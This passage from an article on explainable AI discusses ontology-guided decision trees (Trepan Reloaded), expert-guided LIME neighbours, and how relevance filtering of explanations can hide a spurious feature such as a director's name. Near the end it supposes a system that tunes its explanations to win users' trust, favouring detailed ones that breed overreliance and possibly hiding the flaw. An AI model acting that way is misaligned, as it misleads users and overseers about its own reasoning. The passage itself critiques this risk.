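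They modified Trepan, an older algorithm that explains a black-box model by training a decision tree to imitate it. Trepan chooses each question in the tree by its information gain, $IG$, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the model's output. The new version, Trepan Reloaded, favours general concepts over specific ones:

$$IG'(X) = \bigl(1 - IC(X)\bigr)\,IG(X), \qquad IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log n_X}{\log N}$$

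Here $N$ is the number of concepts in the ontology, and $n_X$ is the number that fall under feature $X$, including $X$ itself. A very general concept has an $IC$ near 0 and keeps almost all its information gain. In the researchers' example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has an $IC$ of 0.73 and keeps 27% of its gain. If a feature that specific had a gain of 0.30, its adjusted gain would be 0.08, and the tree would split first on a very general feature with a gain of 0.10. A feature missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of zero, so it can never appear in the tree.

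The researchers tested decision trees for loans and heart disease on 63 volunteers, all students, friends or acquaintances. The volunteers applied a tree to a case, judged statements about which features could affect the outcome, and said what someone could do to change a decision.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, Trepan | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the tree | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
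| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a way to change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

They also measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the original network agree. It fell from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease and from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans, so the tree became easier to read with little loss of overall agreement. But the volunteers' answers counted as correct if they matched the tree. A volunteer could correctly find a change that would make the tree approve a loan, and the network might still refuse it.

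*Concept Tree* (2019) instead uses expert knowledge to group related variables in the tree. In an economic example, eight of the nine variables in the most important part of a Trepan tree concerned the labour market, which a reader could easily miss in a list of technical names. The grouped trees matched Trepan's accuracy and fidelity, but Confalonieri and colleagues point out that nobody tested whether people understood them better.

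Experts can also contribute before an explanation method starts. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) involves experts at two stages without changing the underlying algorithms. Before training, they use interactive charts to turn raw data into more meaningful features, so the model learns from features that an expert can discuss. For a ship, these might describe a turn or a stop instead of a list of positions.

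The second stage uses expert knowledge to guide the creation of synthetic neighbours, the altered copies of a case that methods such as LIME use to probe a model. Random changes could produce a ship that is at anchor and travelling at 20 knots, and the model's prediction for such a case reveals little about how it classifies real ships. The researchers tried the approach on predicting COVID-19 incidence and classifying ships' movements, and explored using language models to help experts write the programs that generate neighbours. They report that the models agreed better with expert reasoning and that the quality of the neighbours improved.

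Better neighbours, the similar cases used to build an explanation, could make the explanation more faithful as well as more sensible. Confalonieri and colleagues describe some evidence for this from Doctor XAI, which explains predictions about a patient's next visit. It uses a medical ontology to find similar patients and alter their records, and its explanations can match the model more closely than explanations made without the ontology. Faithfulness is separate from agreement with expert reasoning, because a model can agree with experts more often and still have an inaccurate explanation.

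### When a sensible explanation hides the flaw

An explanation that leaves out whatever readers consider irrelevant may leave out the spurious feature they most need to see. Take the invented review that criticised the plot, acting and ending of a Harmon film, which the classifier correctly called negative mainly because of the director's name. Suppose LIME and the belief prediction model give these results:

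| Word | LIME's weight towards "negative" | Predicted to be relevant? | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 0.38 | No | Grey |
| wooden | 0.03 | Yes | Red |
| badly | 0.02 | Yes | Red |
| lazy | 0.02 | Yes | Red |

The red words account for only 0.07 of the total weight of 0.45, or 16%. A reader who saw 50 explanations like this would probably conclude that the classifier relies on the acting and the plot.

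Now the classifier labels a glowing review of another Harmon film as negative. The filter highlights "superb" and "moving" in blue, and the reader notices that these words contradict the label and rejects it. The filter has helped this reader make the right decision, much as it did in the second experiment, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to find out *why* the classifier was wrong. That person needs to see "Harmon", which is now grey and would be missing if the designers had chosen to hide irrelevant words.

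Similarly, the ontology in the loan study had no entries for credit history or education, so both disappeared from the small loan tree that Trepan Reloaded produced. An applicant reading that tree would not learn that either could matter. Gender became the first question, partly because it is a more general concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed. A reader could easily conclude from its position that the network relies heavily on gender. The average fidelity of the loan trees hardly changed, so that score did not reveal either problem.

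Lai and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between selecting and being faithful. They argue that a selective explanation is meant to keep people from being overwhelmed, not to deceive them, and that users should control what they see. For debugging and high-stakes situations, where they accept that faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the whole original explanation and emphasizing the parts the reader is likely to find relevant.

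Their framework also allows the opposite selection, which emphasises what readers would find *abnormal*. For the Harmon review, this would put the director's name in bright red and the adjectives in grey. An engineer checking the classifier would want this version, while someone judging a single review might prefer the other. The researchers did not test selection for abnormality, and it would not emphasise a spurious feature that the reader thinks is sensible.

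Greying a word out is a safer default than hiding it, but readers may still ignore it. A display could also state how much of the total weight the greyed-out words carry. In the example, the note "84% of the evidence is in grey" would be hard to overlook. Choosing a readable model, as in the search for fast decision trees, also avoids the problem. A tree that tested only whether Harmon was the director would be very quick to use, and the search might well return it if it were accurate enough, but anyone using it would see that this was its only test.

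The choice of whom to ask also matters. Most film-goers may never have heard of Harmon, while a critic might recognise the name and wonder why it is there. Lai and colleagues add that a developer could misrepresent users' preferences on purpose, for example by choosing the panel that supplies the input.

The risk grows if a system keeps adjusting its explanations to increase users' approval. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and overreliance, while short or absent ones prevented overreliance but reduced trust. A system that learned from trust ratings would therefore choose the detailed explanations. Learning from correct decisions would be better, but the system could still hide "Harmon", as the example shows.

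Researchers who adapt explanations to readers therefore need to measure faithfulness separately. Confalonieri and colleagues measured it as fidelity, alongside people's performance and ratings. Lai and colleagues measured decisions and ratings, but not how much of the classifier's reasoning the filtered highlights still conveyed. A prediction test with a planted flaw could measure this directly. Researchers would show one group the full highlights and another the filtered ones, then ask both how the classifier will label a glowing review of a Harmon film. If the second group answers "positive" more often, the filter has hidden the flaw, even if that group believes it understands the classifier well.
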